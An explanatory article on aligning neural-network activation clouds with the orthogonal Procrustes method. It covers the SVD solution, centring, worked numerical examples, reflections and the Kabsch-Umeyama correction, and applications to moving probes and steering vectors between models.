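# Aligning activation clouds with rotations: the orthogonal Procrustes method, its behaviour on small samples and its error bounds

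## What does it mean to align two activation clouds, and why use only rotations?

The orthogonal Procrustes method takes two sets of points, matched in pairs, and finds the rotation that brings the paired points closest together. Psychologists developed it in the mid-twentieth century to compare the results of statistical analyses of test scores. In neural network research, the points are activation vectors, and the method translates between the internal coordinates of two networks, two layers, or one network under two conditions.

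### From a layer to a cloud

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. The list that a chosen layer produces for one input is an activation vector. Its length d is the width of the layer, which is 4,096 in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. A language model produces one such vector for every word or piece of a word in its text, so a researcher has to pick one of them, often the last, or take their average. The d numbers are the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space, and the points for n inputs form the layer's activation cloud. We can store the cloud as a matrix X with n rows and d columns, one row per input.

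Two clouds X and Y are paired if the i-th row of each comes from the same input or from matching inputs, such as an English sentence and its French translation. Aligning them means finding a single rule that moves every point of X close to its partner in Y. If the rule is a d-by-d matrix R, the goal is XR ≈ Y.

The usual measure of closeness is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The squared norm of XR − Y is the sum of the squared distances between the mapped points and their partners. Suppose that one network places three inputs at (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a second network places the same three at (0, 2), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Before any rotation, the summed squared distance between partners is 8 + 4 + 4 = 16. Rotating the first cloud a quarter-turn anticlockwise reduces the sum to 0, because the two clouds form the same triangle in different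 orientations.

Both triangles in this example have their average at the origin. Real clouds seldom do, and a rotation about the origin cannot correct for a shift. Centring removes the shift by subtracting each cloud's mean vector before the fit. *Generalized Procrustes Analysis* (Gower, 1975) showed that the best fit always makes the two means coincide, so centring does not worsen the fit. One then maps a new activation from the first cloud to the second by subtracting the first cloud's mean, rotating, and adding the second cloud's mean.

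### Why the coordinates differ in the first place

Two networks with the same design and training data usually produce different activations for the same input if they start training from different random weights. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) shows this with five autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, trained separately on the same handwritten digits. When each network's activation cloud is plotted along its own directions of greatest spread, the five plots look nearly alike, with the same clusters of digits in the same arrangement. The other four clouds no longer show that arrangement when they are plotted along the first network's directions.

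*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives part of the explanation, which is algebraic. The next layer first multiplies the activations X by a weight matrix W. If we replace X by XA, for any invertible matrix A, and W by A⁻¹W, the product is still XW, so the network's output doesn't change. The network's behaviour therefore doesn't determine the layer's coordinates.

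That argument applies to stretches as well as rotations, so the reason to prefer rotations must come from how networks are trained. Networks commonly start from weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution that is the same in every direction. Kornblith and colleagues point out that applying a fixed rotation to the activations therefore leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged. Stretching them changes it, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. They also found that the activations of networks trained from different random starts vary most along similar directions. If two networks share these directions, a map between them needs little stretching.

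The coordinates are not entirely arbitrary, though. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared image-recognition networks trained from different random starts, gradually rotating their coordinates towards a random basis. The networks' activations matched best neuron by neuron in the original coordinates, and the match worsened as the rotation increased. The same trend held between networks of different design. This is probably because these networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which singles out the neuron axes. The Procrustes method can still be used, since reordering neurons is itself an orthogonal map, but a random rotation is a poor model of how two such networks differ.

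### Rotations, reflections and stretches

An orthogonal map is a linear map that preserves all lengths and angles. Its matrix R satisfies RᵀR = I, which means its columns have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The inverse of R is therefore its transpose, so if R is the best orthogonal map from X to Y, Rᵀ is the best orthogonal map from Y back to X.

An orthogonal map is either a pure rotation, with determinant +1, or a map that includes a reflection, with determinant −1. The determinant is the factor by which a linear map multiplies volumes, with a minus sign if the map turns left hands into right hands. On a sheet of paper, rotating the letter b can produce q, but producing d requires a reflection. Papers on neural networks often use "rotation" for both kinds.

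A general linear map can also stretch, as the singular value decomposition shows. This decomposition writes any matrix A as a product U S Vᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is zero except for non-negative numbers on its diagonal, the singular values. Every linear map is therefore a rotation, then a stretch along the coordinate axes, then another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). In two dimensions, the first rotation leaves a circle unchanged, the stretch makes it an ellipse, and the second rotation tilts the ellipse.

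The shear that moves (x, y) to (x + y, y) turns an upright square into a leaning parallelogram. It equals a clockwise turn of 58.3 degrees, then a stretch by a factor of 1.618 along the horizontal axis and a squeeze by a factor of 0.618 along the vertical one, then an anticlockwise turn of 31.7 degrees. Without the middle step, the two turns combine into one clockwise turn of 26.6 degrees, which is the rotation closest to the shear. The Procrustes solution does the same with the cross-covariance matrix M = XᵀY, whose entries record how strongly each coordinate of the first centred cloud varies with each coordinate of the second. It decomposes M into U S Vᵀ, drops S, and keeps R = UVᵀ.

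### The families of maps, and how many numbers each one needs

Families of maps differ greatly in how many numbers must be chosen to fit one. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, describes the main families by what each preserves. The counts below follow from the definitions.

| Family | What it can do | Free numbers | At d = 4,096 |
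|---|---|---|---|
| Pure rotation or orthogonal map | turn (and reflect) | d(d − 1)/2 | 8,386,560 |
| The same with one scale factor | also enlarge or shrink everything equally | d(d − 1)/2 + 1 | 8,386,561 |
| General linear map | also stretch and shear | d² | 16,777,216 |
| Affine map | also shift | d² + d | 16,781,312 |

The first count comes from the condition RᵀR = I. The matrix R has d² entries, and the condition imposes d(d + 1)/2 independent equations on them, which leaves d(d − 1)/2 free parameters. In the plane that is one angle, and in ordinary space three. Allowing reflections adds a choice between two kinds of map but no more free parameters. The shift in the last row takes 4,096 numbers, and centring can add a shift to any of the other families with the same number of extra parameters.

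The single scale factor is useful when one network's activations are larger than the other's, but it makes the fit depend on which cloud is fitted to which. Gower noted that the scale that best fits the first cloud to the second is not the inverse of the scale that best fits the second to the first. Without scaling, the misfit is the same in both directions.

### What a rotation gives up, and what it gains

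A rotation cannot stretch or shear. If the second network spreads its points twice as widely as the first along one direction, and equally widely along all others, no rotation will remove the difference, even with more data. Klabunde and colleagues note that rotation is also unsuitable for some word representations whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright", because the rotated axes lose those meanings.

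Using only rotations helps when pairs are few. In 4,096 dimensions, 500 pairs supply about two million numbers, well short of what is needed to determine either a general linear map or a rotation. A general linear map can usually send 500 points exactly onto any 500 targets. It would fit just as perfectly if someone had shuffled the list of partners, so a perfect fit on those pairs is no evidence that the two clouds are related. Similarly, Kornblith and colleagues proved that a similarity measure unchanged by invertible linear maps gives the same score to all full-rank clouds with no more points than dimensions. By contrast, an orthogonal map can fit exactly after centring only if every distance between two points in the first cloud equals the distance between their partners in the second, so with real data some misfit almost always remains.

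In practice, people rarely fit a general linear map without penalizing the size of its entries. The penalized version, called a ridge map, is the usual alternative to a rotation. The penalty discourages extreme entries but still allows stretching. Which map predicts new activations better depends on how much stretching the true relation involves and how many pairs there are to learn from. With enough pairs, the ridge map should predict better if the true relation involves stretching.

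A second advantage of rotations is that they transform probes and steering vectors in the same way. A probe is a direction w that a researcher uses to read a property off an activation, such as whether a sentence is positive, by taking the dot product of the two. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to an activation to change what the model does. Under a general linear map, the two need different treatment. If the map doubles the first coordinate, the steering vector (1, 0) becomes (2, 0), but the probe (1, 0) has to become (½, 0) to keep its readings the same.

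*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that probes failed in every transfer into Gemma, a Google model, when they were moved with a fitted linear map using the rule for steering vectors. A Procrustes map did about as well as the correct rule for probes in 10 of 12 transfers, though the study did not test steering with it.

### Where the method came from and where people use it

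The manual entry for the *procrustes* command in the statistics package Stata traces early work back to Mosier in 1939 and Green in 1952. The name appears in Hurley and Cattell's 1962 paper, *The procrustes program*, which concerned factor analysis, a technique for explaining many test scores by a few underlying traits. They wanted to rotate a set of factors towards a structure that a theory predicted. In the Greek tale, as Gower tells it, Procrustes was an innkeeper who stretched travellers or cut off their limbs to make them fit the bed. The name fits poorly with a method that allows no stretching, and Gower thought it better suited the version that includes scaling.

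Peter Schönemann solved the problem in general in a 1964 thesis and published the solution in 1966. Unlike Green's earlier solution, his does not require matrices of full column rank. This matters for activations because a cloud with fewer points than dimensions never has full column rank.

In 1965 Grace Wahba posed nearly the same problem in engineering. She asked how to find a satellite's orientation from directions measured on board, such as those to the sun or known stars, and the same directions in a fixed reference frame. Markley, in *Statistical Attitude Determination*, shows that this is the orthogonal Procrustes problem with the added condition that the determinant must be +1, since a satellite can rotate but cannot be reflected. An orientation has three free parameters and each measured direction determines two, so at least two directions are needed.

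Researchers in language technology first used the method on word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues used a small dictionary to fit a linear map between the embeddings of two languages. Xing and colleagues required the map to be orthogonal in 2015, and later studies found that orthogonal maps retrieved the right translation more often.

Researchers now align activation clouds mostly to compare networks, move tools between them, and match languages. When comparing two networks, they use the misfit that remains after the best rotation to measure how differently the networks arrange the same inputs. To move a tool between models, Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, fitted a rotation on 1,446 words between a text-only language model and a model that also processes images. They used it to carry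 over the direction from "dog" to "elephant", which was not among the fitted words. When they added the result to the second model's internal representation of a dog photo, the model answered that it saw an elephant. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) uses fitted maps, not only rotations, to apply one model's probes and steering vectors to another. For steering, it maps an activation into the other model's space, adds the steering vector there, and maps the resulting change back. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) centres the activations for each language and rotates them onto the English ones, so that a model's judgement of a factual claim depends less on the claim's language. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fits rotations between models that each learned a single language. As with word embeddings, rotations worked better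 than more flexible maps, in this case at retrieving matching sentences.

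## How is the best orthogonal map computed?

Computing the best orthogonal map takes two matrix products and one singular value decomposition. It needs no iterative search, because the map affects the summed squared distance through only one number.

### Expanding the squared error

Take two centred clouds X and Y of the same width d, and write ‖A‖ for the Frobenius norm of a matrix A. The squared norm ‖A‖² equals the trace of AᵀA, where the trace (tr) is the sum of a square matrix's diagonal entries. Applying this to XR − Y and multiplying out gives

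‖XR − Y‖² = ‖XR‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY).

An orthogonal map preserves lengths, so ‖XR‖² equals ‖X‖² for every candidate R. Since XᵀY is the cross-covariance matrix M, the error becomes

‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀM).

Only the last term depends on R, so the map with the smallest error is the one with the largest tr(RᵀM). This trace is the sum, over all inputs, of the dot product between the mapped point and its partner. The best map therefore aligns the points with their partners as well as possible overall, with long vectors counting for more than short ones.

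This simplification depends on measuring error with the Frobenius norm. Arias-Castro, Javanmard and Pelletier (2019) point out in *Perturbation Bounds for Procrustes, Classical Scaling, and Trilateration* that the problem has no closed-form solution in general under other matrix norms. They know of none even for the operator norm, which measures a matrix by its largest singular value.

### Finding the maximum

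Now replace M with its singular value decomposition U S Vᵀ. The trace of a product stays the same when the last factor moves to the front, so

tr(RᵀU S Vᵀ) = tr(VᵀRᵀU S) = tr(ZS), with Z = VᵀRᵀU.

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too. Because S is diagonal, tr(ZS) = z₁₁s₁ + z₂₂s₂ + … + z_dd s_d. Every column of Z has length one, so no entry of Z can exceed 1. The singular values sᵢ are never negative, so the trace cannot exceed their sum, s₁ + s₂ + … + s_d.

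The trace reaches this bound when Z is the identity matrix. Setting VᵀRᵀU = I and solving for R gives R = UVᵀ.

*A Purely Algebraic Justification of the Kabsch-Umeyama Algorithm* (Lawrence, Bernal and Witzgall, 2019) uses the same bound as the first step of a longer proof for pure rotations. Earlier proofs of that result used Lagrange multipliers, a calculus technique for optimising under constraints.

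Geometrically, the columns of U are directions in the first cloud, the columns of V are directions in the second, and each singular value measures how strongly a pair of directions varies together. R sends each column of U to the matching column of V. If a singular value is zero, its entry of Z has no effect on the trace, so the best map is unique only if all the singular values are positive, as *A geodesic convexity-like structure for the polar decomposition of a square matrix* (2024) notes.

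### The remaining misfit and the best scale

Putting the maximum back into the expanded error gives the misfit that remains after the best rotation:

‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_d).

The misfit therefore follows from the singular values alone, without computing R. *Efficient Optimization with Orthogonality Constraint* (2025) uses this exact value to measure how far iterative optimisation methods are from the best solution.

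Allowing one scale factor c changes the error to c²‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2c tr(RᵀM). For any positive c, the same R is best. Writing Σs for the sum of the singular values, the error is then a quadratic in c with its minimum at

c = Σs / ‖X‖².

Crosilla, in *Procrustes Analysis and Geodetic Sciences*, credits the extension with a scale factor to Schönemann and Carroll in 1970. With the best scale, the misfit falls to ‖Y‖² − (Σs)²/‖X‖², which is a fraction 1 − (Σs / (‖X‖‖Y‖))² of ‖Y‖². The ratio Σs / (‖X‖‖Y‖) is the shape similarity of the two clouds. It equals 1 if a rotation and a rescaling fit exactly, and unlike the scale c, it is the same whether X is mapped to Y or Y to X.

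### The procedure, starting from raw activations

*LDLE* (2021) derives Gower's result that the best fit makes the two means coincide by setting the derivative of the error to zero. This leaves the ordinary Procrustes problem for the centred clouds. Lawrence and colleagues calculated that a wrong shift increases the error by n times the squared distance between the second mean and the point to which the map sends the first mean.

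The full procedure has five steps:

1. Compute mean_X and mean_Y, the average rows of the two clouds, from the fitting pairs only, and subtract them from the rows.
2. Form the d-by-d matrix M = XᵀY from the centred clouds.
3. Decompose M into U S Vᵀ.
4. Multiply to get R = UVᵀ.
5. Map a new activation x from the first cloud to (x − mean_X)R + mean_Y.

The means are part of the fitted map, just as R is. A new activation often arrives alone, so it has no mean of its own to subtract. Including held-out test pairs in the means would also leak information from the test into the fit.

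Without centring, the matrix in step 2 would be M + n mean_Xᵀ mean_Y. If the means are large compared with the spread of the points, the second term dominates, and the fit mostly turns one mean towards the other. Sharma, Pal and Zouaq (2026) found such clouds in *Rotate2Think* when fitting a rotation from a language model's average activation over a question to its average activation over the reasoning it then writes. The vectors in each cloud pointed nearly the same way, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.93 to their own mean, but the cosine similarity between the two means was only about 0.66.

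Sharma and colleagues centred both clouds, and their predicted vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.96 with the actual ones. Much of that score comes from adding mean_Y back in the last step, since always predicting mean_Y would already score about 0.93. Comparing predictions and targets after subtracting the mean would show what the rotation contributes.

Software often performs only part of the procedure. For example, the orthogonal Procrustes function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, computes R without centring or rescaling the input matrices. It also returns the sum of the singular values as "scale", which must be divided by ‖X‖² to get the scale factor c.

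Sharma and colleagues apply their matrix to column vectors, so their solution is the transpose of R. Mixing up the two conventions rotates the cloud in the wrong direction.

### A worked example

Suppose three inputs have activations (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, −1) in the first network, and (0.1, 1.9), (−1.0, 0.1) and (0.9, −2.0) in the second. The second set is the first rotated anticlockwise by 90 degrees, with errors of up to 0.1 in each coordinate. Both sets already have their mean at the origin, so centring changes nothing.

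Each entry of M is the dot product of a column of X with a column of Y. The top left entry is 2 × 0.1 + 0 × (−1.0) + (−2) × 0.9 = −1.6. The other three follow in the same way, and M has rows (−1.6, 7.8) and (−1.9, 2.1).

The singular values of M are about 8.34 and 1.37. The columns of U are (0.954, 0.301) and (−0.301, 0.954), and the columns of V are (−0.252, 0.968) and (−0.968, −0.252). Multiplying U by Vᵀ gives

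R ≈ rows (0.051, 0.999) and (−0.999, 0.051).

This is an anticlockwise turn of about 87 degrees. The same angle separates the first columns of U and V, which point at 17.5 and 104.6 degrees anticlockwise from the horizontal axis.

The squared norms of X and Y are 10 and 9.44, and the singular values sum to 9.713, so the misfit is 10 + 9.44 − 2 × 9.713 ≈ 0.014. The mapped points land at (0.103, 1.997), (−0.999, 0.051) and (0.896, −2.049). Their squared distances from their partners are about 0.0095, 0.0024 and 0.0024, which also sum to about 0.014.

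The exact quarter-turn that generated the data leaves a misfit of 0.04, nearly three times that of the fitted rotation. The fitted rotation does better on these three pairs because it slightly fits their errors, which makes it worse for new points. Applying the transpose of R by mistake gives a misfit of 38.8.

The best scale factor is 9.713 / 10 ≈ 0.971, which reduces the misfit to 0.006. The shape similarity is 0.9997.

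### Why the solution is the polar factor of M

A complex number has a size and an angle, and a square matrix splits in a similar way into a stretch and an orthogonal map. Since VᵀV = I, inserting it into the decomposition of M gives

M = U S Vᵀ = (UVᵀ)(V S Vᵀ) = RP.

The matrix P = V S Vᵀ is symmetric and has the singular values as its eigenvalues, so it only stretches along perpendicular axes. The factorisation of M into R and P is called the polar decomposition, and R, the Procrustes solution, is the polar factor of M.

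The polar factor is also the orthogonal matrix closest to M. The squared distance between an orthogonal matrix R and M is d + ‖M‖² − 2 tr(RᵀM). Only the trace depends on R, so minimising this distance is the same problem as aligning the clouds.

At the solution M = RP, so RᵀM = P must be symmetric. If its entries (i, j) and (j, i) differed, a further small rotation in the plane of coordinates i and j would increase the trace. *Proximal algorithms for constrained composite optimization, with applications to solving low-rank SDPs* (2019) also derives this symmetry.

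In the example, the exact quarter-turn gives RᵀM the rows (1.9, −2.1) and (−1.6, 7.8). The off-diagonal entries differ, so a better rotation exists. The fitted rotation gives the rows (1.82, −1.70) and (−1.70, 7.90), and the trace rises from 9.70 to 9.71. A quick test of any computed solution is whether RᵀM is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues.

### What it costs

Forming M takes about nd² multiplications, and decomposing it takes on the order of d³ operations. At d = 4,096, d³ is about 69 billion, which ordinary hardware can handle. Sharma and colleagues report that their fit takes seconds.

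The computation time grows with the cube of the number of dimensions, which makes the method impractical for much wider clouds. Andreella and Finos (2020), in *Procrustes analysis for high-dimensional data*, aligned brain scans from different people. Each scan had roughly 200,000 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each treated as a dimension, and only a few hundred time points. With that many dimensions, M has 40 billion entries and takes up 320 gigabytes in double precision.

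With few pairs, most of that matrix is redundant. The n points of X lie in a subspace of at most n dimensions. Let Q_X be a d-by-n matrix whose columns are perpendicular, have length one and span that subspace, and let Q_Y do the same for Y. Then

M = Q_X (XQ_X)ᵀ(YQ_Y) Q_Yᵀ.

The product in the middle, (XQ_X)ᵀ(YQ_Y), is only n by n. M has the same singular values plus extra zeros, and multiplying the small matrix's left and right singular vectors by Q_X and Q_Y, respectively, gives those of M. Andreella and Finos proved that this shortcut reaches the same maximum as the full problem. Its running time grows with dn² instead of d³, and its memory with dn instead of d². For 200,000 dimensions and 200 rows, that cuts the operation count by a factor of about a million and the memory by about a thousand.

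The two routes fit the pairs equally well but produce different maps. Andreella and Finos note that the map from the shortcut has rank at most n, so it sends every direction perpendicular to the fitting points to zero. The full decomposition instead rotates those directions arbitrarily, because their singular values are zero. The two maps can therefore give quite different results for a new activation.

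### Clouds of different widths

Two networks often have layers of different widths. If X has d₁ columns and Y has d₂, M is a d₁-by-d₂ matrix and no orthogonal matrix can map one cloud to the other. We can still use the thin singular value decomposition, which keeps only as many singular vectors as the smaller width, and we can also drop any whose singular value is zero. The product R = UVᵀ is then a partial isometry, which acts as a rotation, possibly with a reflection, on the subspace that the columns of U span and sends everything perpendicular to that subspace to zero.

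Murphy and Brostow fitted a map of this kind on 1,446 words, from Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, to the image-processing part of the second model, which has 1,024. The map's rank can't exceed either width, and it can't exceed n − 1 because centring n points removes one dimension. Here the limit is the smaller width, 1,024, so the map discards at least 3,072 of Llama's dimensions.

If the target cloud has more dimensions than the source, the partial isometry can preserve all lengths, and UVᵀ still minimises the squared distance. If it has fewer, ‖XR‖² depends on which directions the map discards, so it is no longer a constant term in the error. *A generalized power iteration method for solving quadratic problem* (2017) calls this second case the unbalanced Procrustes problem and solves it by iteration.

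When the targets have fewer dimensions than the points, UVᵀ can fit much worse than the best least-squares map with orthonormal columns. For the points (2, 0), (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (0, −1), with the one-dimensional targets 1, 1, −1 and −1, M is the column (4, 2), and UVᵀ is that column scaled to length one, (0.894, 0.447). Its sum of squared errors is 1.86, whereas the unit column (0.5, 0.866) gives only 0.04.

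In the wide-to-narrow case, UVᵀ solves a slightly different problem, the ordinary Procrustes problem obtained by adding columns of zeros to Y until it is as wide as X. UVᵀ is the part of that problem's solution that maps X to the original columns of Y. The error in the padded problem also counts whatever the rotation sends into the zero columns, so minimizing it favours maps that keep as much of the first cloud as possible.

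### The link to ridge regression

A ridge map W minimises ‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Its solution is

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹M.

When λ is small, the inverse of XᵀX undoes the first cloud's pattern of variation, which amplifies directions in which that cloud varies little. As λ grows, λI dominates XᵀX and W tends to M/λ. Murphy and Brostow point out that the Procrustes solution is therefore the polar factor of the matrix that a heavily penalised ridge map approaches.

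In the worked example, the least-squares map without a penalty has rows (0.05, 0.95) and (−1.0, 0.1) and fits all three pairs exactly, including their errors. Its polar factor, the nearest rotation, is a turn of 85.6 degrees with a misfit of 0.020. Fitting the rotation directly gives a different result, a turn of 87 degrees with a misfit of 0.014. At λ = 1,000, W is almost exactly M/1,000, and its polar factor is very close to the Procrustes solution.

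Murphy and Brostow came close to this limit when they fitted ridge maps from image classifiers, trained without text, to language models. They chose the penalty that worked best on held-out classes, which was so large that W was nearly proportional to M. The rotation achieved 85% of the ridge map's steering effect.

Even in the limit of a heavy penalty, the ridge map multiplies each direction by its singular value, so in the example it stretches the first direction about six times as much as the second. The rotation gives both directions the same weight, even if the two clouds vary together only weakly along one of them.

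## How is a reflection ruled out, and when should it be?

The best orthogonal map, R = UVᵀ, may include a reflection. In some problems a reflection is physically impossible, so the answer must be a pure rotation. If R includes a reflection, changing one sign in the formula gives a rotation instead.

### Why the formula can return a reflection

Determinants multiply, so det M = det U × det S × det V. The singular values on the diagonal of S are never negative. If none is zero, det M has the same sign as det U × det V, which is the determinant of R. In that case, the best orthogonal map includes a reflection exactly when det M is negative.

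This can happen because the second cloud is a mirror image of the first, or because the true relation is a pure rotation but the points barely extend in some direction, so that a little noise there reverses the sign. Umeyama noted in a 1991 computer vision paper that two 1987 methods for matching point sets sometimes gave a reflection when the data were severely corrupted.

If the smallest singular value s_d is zero, det M is also zero and so has no sign. The determinant of UVᵀ then depends on how the software sets the columns of U and V that M does not determine.

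### The correction and its cost

The correction is to flip the sign of the last column of U whenever det(UVᵀ) is −1. This gives

R₊ = U diag(1, …, 1, −1) Vᵀ,

which has determinant +1. The last column is the one to flip because it belongs to the smallest singular value. The procedure is known as the Kabsch-Umeyama algorithm, after Umeyama and Wolfgang Kabsch, who published a method for superimposing molecules in 1976. For wide clouds, it is safer to compute the determinant of UVᵀ than that of M, because a product of thousands of singular values is often too large or too small for a computer to store.

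The loss of fit from ruling out a reflection follows from the trace that the best map maximises, tr(ZS) with Z = VᵀRᵀU. If det(UVᵀ) is −1 and R is a pure rotation, then det Z is −1, so Z cannot be the identity matrix. Choosing R₊ makes Z = diag(1, …, 1, −1), so the trace is s₁ + … + s_{d−1} − s_d.

Lawrence and colleagues proved that no other pure rotation does better. Their argument, slightly shortened, runs as follows:

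1. An orthogonal matrix Z with determinant −1 reverses some direction. Since Z + I = Z(I + Zᵀ), we have det(Z + I) = −det(I + Zᵀ) = −det(Z + I), so det(Z + I) is zero. There is therefore a vector x of length one with Zx = −x.
2. Let Z′ = Z + 2xxᵀ. This matrix is also orthogonal, and it acts like Z except that it leaves x alone instead of reversing it.
3. Then tr(ZS) = tr(Z′S) − 2xᵀSx. The first term is at most the sum of the singular values, as for any orthogonal matrix. The number xᵀSx is a weighted average of the singular values, so it is at least s_d.

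The trace is therefore at most s₁ + … + s_d − 2s_d, and R₊ attains this bound. The squared error contains −2 times the trace, so ruling out reflections raises the squared error by exactly 4s_d.

In few dimensions, ruling out a reflection can increase the misfit a lot. In the earlier worked example, the best map for the three pairs was a rotation of about 87 degrees, with a misfit of 0.014. If the second network had stored its two neurons in the opposite order, the columns of Y and of M would swap places, the singular values would stay at 8.34 and 1.37, and the determinant of M would change from 11.46 to −11.46. The best orthogonal map would then be a reflection, still with a misfit of 0.014, while the best rotation would have a misfit of 0.014 + 4 × 1.37, or about 5.5.

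In many dimensions, ruling out a reflection always loses only a small part of the reduction in squared error. The best map reduces the squared error by 2(s₁ + … + s_d), and ruling out a reflection loses at most 4s_d of that. The smallest singular value, s_d, cannot exceed the average one, so the loss is at most a fraction 2/d of the reduction, which is less than 0.05% at d = 4,096.

### Why the correction is free when pairs are few

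After centring, M has rank at most n − 1, so whenever there are no more pairs than dimensions, s_d is zero and the correction does not worsen the fit. With 500 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,597 singular values are zero.

Turning over a paper cutout of the letter b makes it a d. This change requires a reflection in the plane, but a pure rotation can do it in three dimensions. Likewise, when a cloud of points leaves some dimension unused, a pure rotation through that dimension can have the same effect on the points as a reflection.

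The flip changes the map without changing the misfit. It reverses one direction that the fit does not determine, so the flipped map sends a new activation with a component along that direction to a different point. With few pairs, the determinant of a fitted map is therefore no evidence about whether the true relation includes a reflection.

### Problems in which reflections are impossible

Molecules are the classic case for ruling out reflections. Many exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, that no rotation can turn into each other. Superimposing two molecules with a method that allows reflections can hide this difference. Diamond (2006), in *Measurement of rotations and strains from coordinates*, explains that a negative determinant means the two sets of atoms fit best after one is inverted, and so have opposite handedness. The determinant's sign is therefore worth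 checking before it is corrected. Diamond also describes methods based on the rotation's axis and angle, which never produce a reflection, and a simple separate test for handedness.

In the satellite problem, when only two directions are measured, the 3-by-3 matrix that takes the place of M has rank two, and a rotation and a reflection fit equally well. Requiring a determinant of +1 selects the rotation. *Equivariant Latent Alignment via Flow Matching under Group Symmetries* (2026) writes out Markley's solution, which has the same form as R₊. The same condition applies to camera positions, and *Camera Pose Revisited* (2026) uses the flip to find the rotation nearest to a given matrix.

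Reflections should also be ruled out when many small rotations are multiplied along a path. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy*, move an input image around a small closed loop and fit a rotation from the activation cloud near each point to the cloud near the next. They multiply the rotations and measure how far the product is from the identity matrix, which indicates how much the representation twists along the loop. If neighbouring points are close, the true rotation between them is close to the identity. A reflection reverses at least one direction, so its Frobenius distance from the identity is at least 2. A reflection in the chain is therefore an error, and Sevetlidis and Pavlidis allow only pure rotations.

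That argument is stronger than the paper's experimental evidence. The main text reports that allowing reflections raised the twist score by about 5 × 10⁻⁷ on average, but an appendix table gives the same score, 6.42 × 10⁻⁷, with and without them. Neither result shows whether reflections should be allowed, because in the estimator the paper describes, the two clouds at each step consist of the same points with the same centre, so the best map is the identity in both cases.

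Taking a real matrix logarithm also requires a pure rotation. Söderkvist (1993), in *Perturbation analysis of the orthogonal procrustes problem*, uses the fact that every pure rotation is the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix K, one in which entry (i, j) is the negative of entry (j, i). We can therefore apply part of a rotation. For example, the exponential of K/2 applies half of it. No real matrix is half of a reflection, because applying it twice would give a determinant that is the square of a real number, which cannot be −1.

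### Two separately trained networks

Before seeing any data, there is no reason to expect a rotation more than a reflection between two networks trained from different random weights. Swapping two neurons is a reflection, an orthogonal map with determinant −1, and neither a reflection nor a rotation changes the Gaussian distribution of the starting weights.

If we allow only pure rotations and measure the difference between two networks by the misfit that remains, a network differs from a copy of itself with two neurons swapped, provided it has more inputs than dimensions and no unused direction. The squared difference is 4s_d, when it should be zero. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) defines distances between networks both with and without reflections. For separately trained networks, the version with reflections is the better choice.

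The determinant's sign has even less meaning after truncation if each cloud is reduced to its own leading directions. Each direction can equally well point either way, and reversing one flips the sign of the fitted map's determinant without changing the clouds. Truncation also removes the weak directions, which makes the smallest remaining singular value larger, so forcing a rotation unnecessarily adds more fitting error.

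If a later step requires a pure rotation, one can add a column of zeros to both clouds. The determinant's sign can then be corrected in the extra dimension without worsening the fit, so the best pure rotation in d + 1 dimensions fits as well as the best orthogonal map in d. If that map is a reflection, however, points moved halfway through the rotation will generally lie outside the original space.

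### How a small change in M can change the answer

Ruling out reflections also affects how sensitive the answer is to noise. Two small examples show that it can help or hurt.

For M = diag(1, 0.001), the best orthogonal map is the identity. If the last entry changes by −0.002, so that M = diag(1, −0.001), the best orthogonal map becomes the reflection diag(1, −1). Its distance from the identity is 2, a thousand times the size of the change in M. For a rotation by an angle θ, the trace is 1.001 cos θ before the change and 0.999 cos θ after it. Both are largest at θ = 0, so the best rotation is still the identity.

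Take M = diag(1, −1). The best orthogonal map is the reflection diag(1, −1), and small changes to M barely move it. For a pure rotation the trace is cos θ − cos θ, which is zero at every angle, so all pure rotations are equally good. Adding 0.01 to the top left entry of M makes the identity the best rotation, subtracting 0.01 from that entry makes it a half-turn, and adding 0.01 to an off-diagonal entry makes it a quarter-turn. *An Analysis of SVD for Deep Rotation Estimation* (Levinson, Esteves and colleagues, 2020) uses the same matrix to show that the best rotation is not always unique.

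Twice this matrix arises when the first network places four points at the corners of a square, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the second places them at the same corners in the opposite order. A reflection matches all four pairs exactly, but every rotation leaves a misfit of 8.

Turning the best map by an extra angle θ in the plane of the i-th and j-th singular directions raises the error by 2(sᵢ + sⱼ)(1 − cos θ). If sᵢ + sⱼ is small, the error hardly changes with the angle, so a little noise can turn the best map a long way. The map is least stable in the plane of the last two directions, where the sum is s_{d−1} + s_d. If det M is negative, the best pure rotation reverses the last direction, and the sum becomes s_{d−1} − s_d.

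Another weakness of the best orthogonal map is that it can switch between a rotation and a reflection when M changes. The best map of the other kind has a squared error only 4s_d higher, where s_d is the smallest singular value of M. A change to M whose largest singular value is below s_d cannot cause the switch.

| Solution | Sign of det M | What must stay well above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Best orthogonal map | either | s_d |
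| Best pure rotation | positive | s_{d−1} + s_d |
| Best pure rotation | negative | s_{d−1} − s_d |

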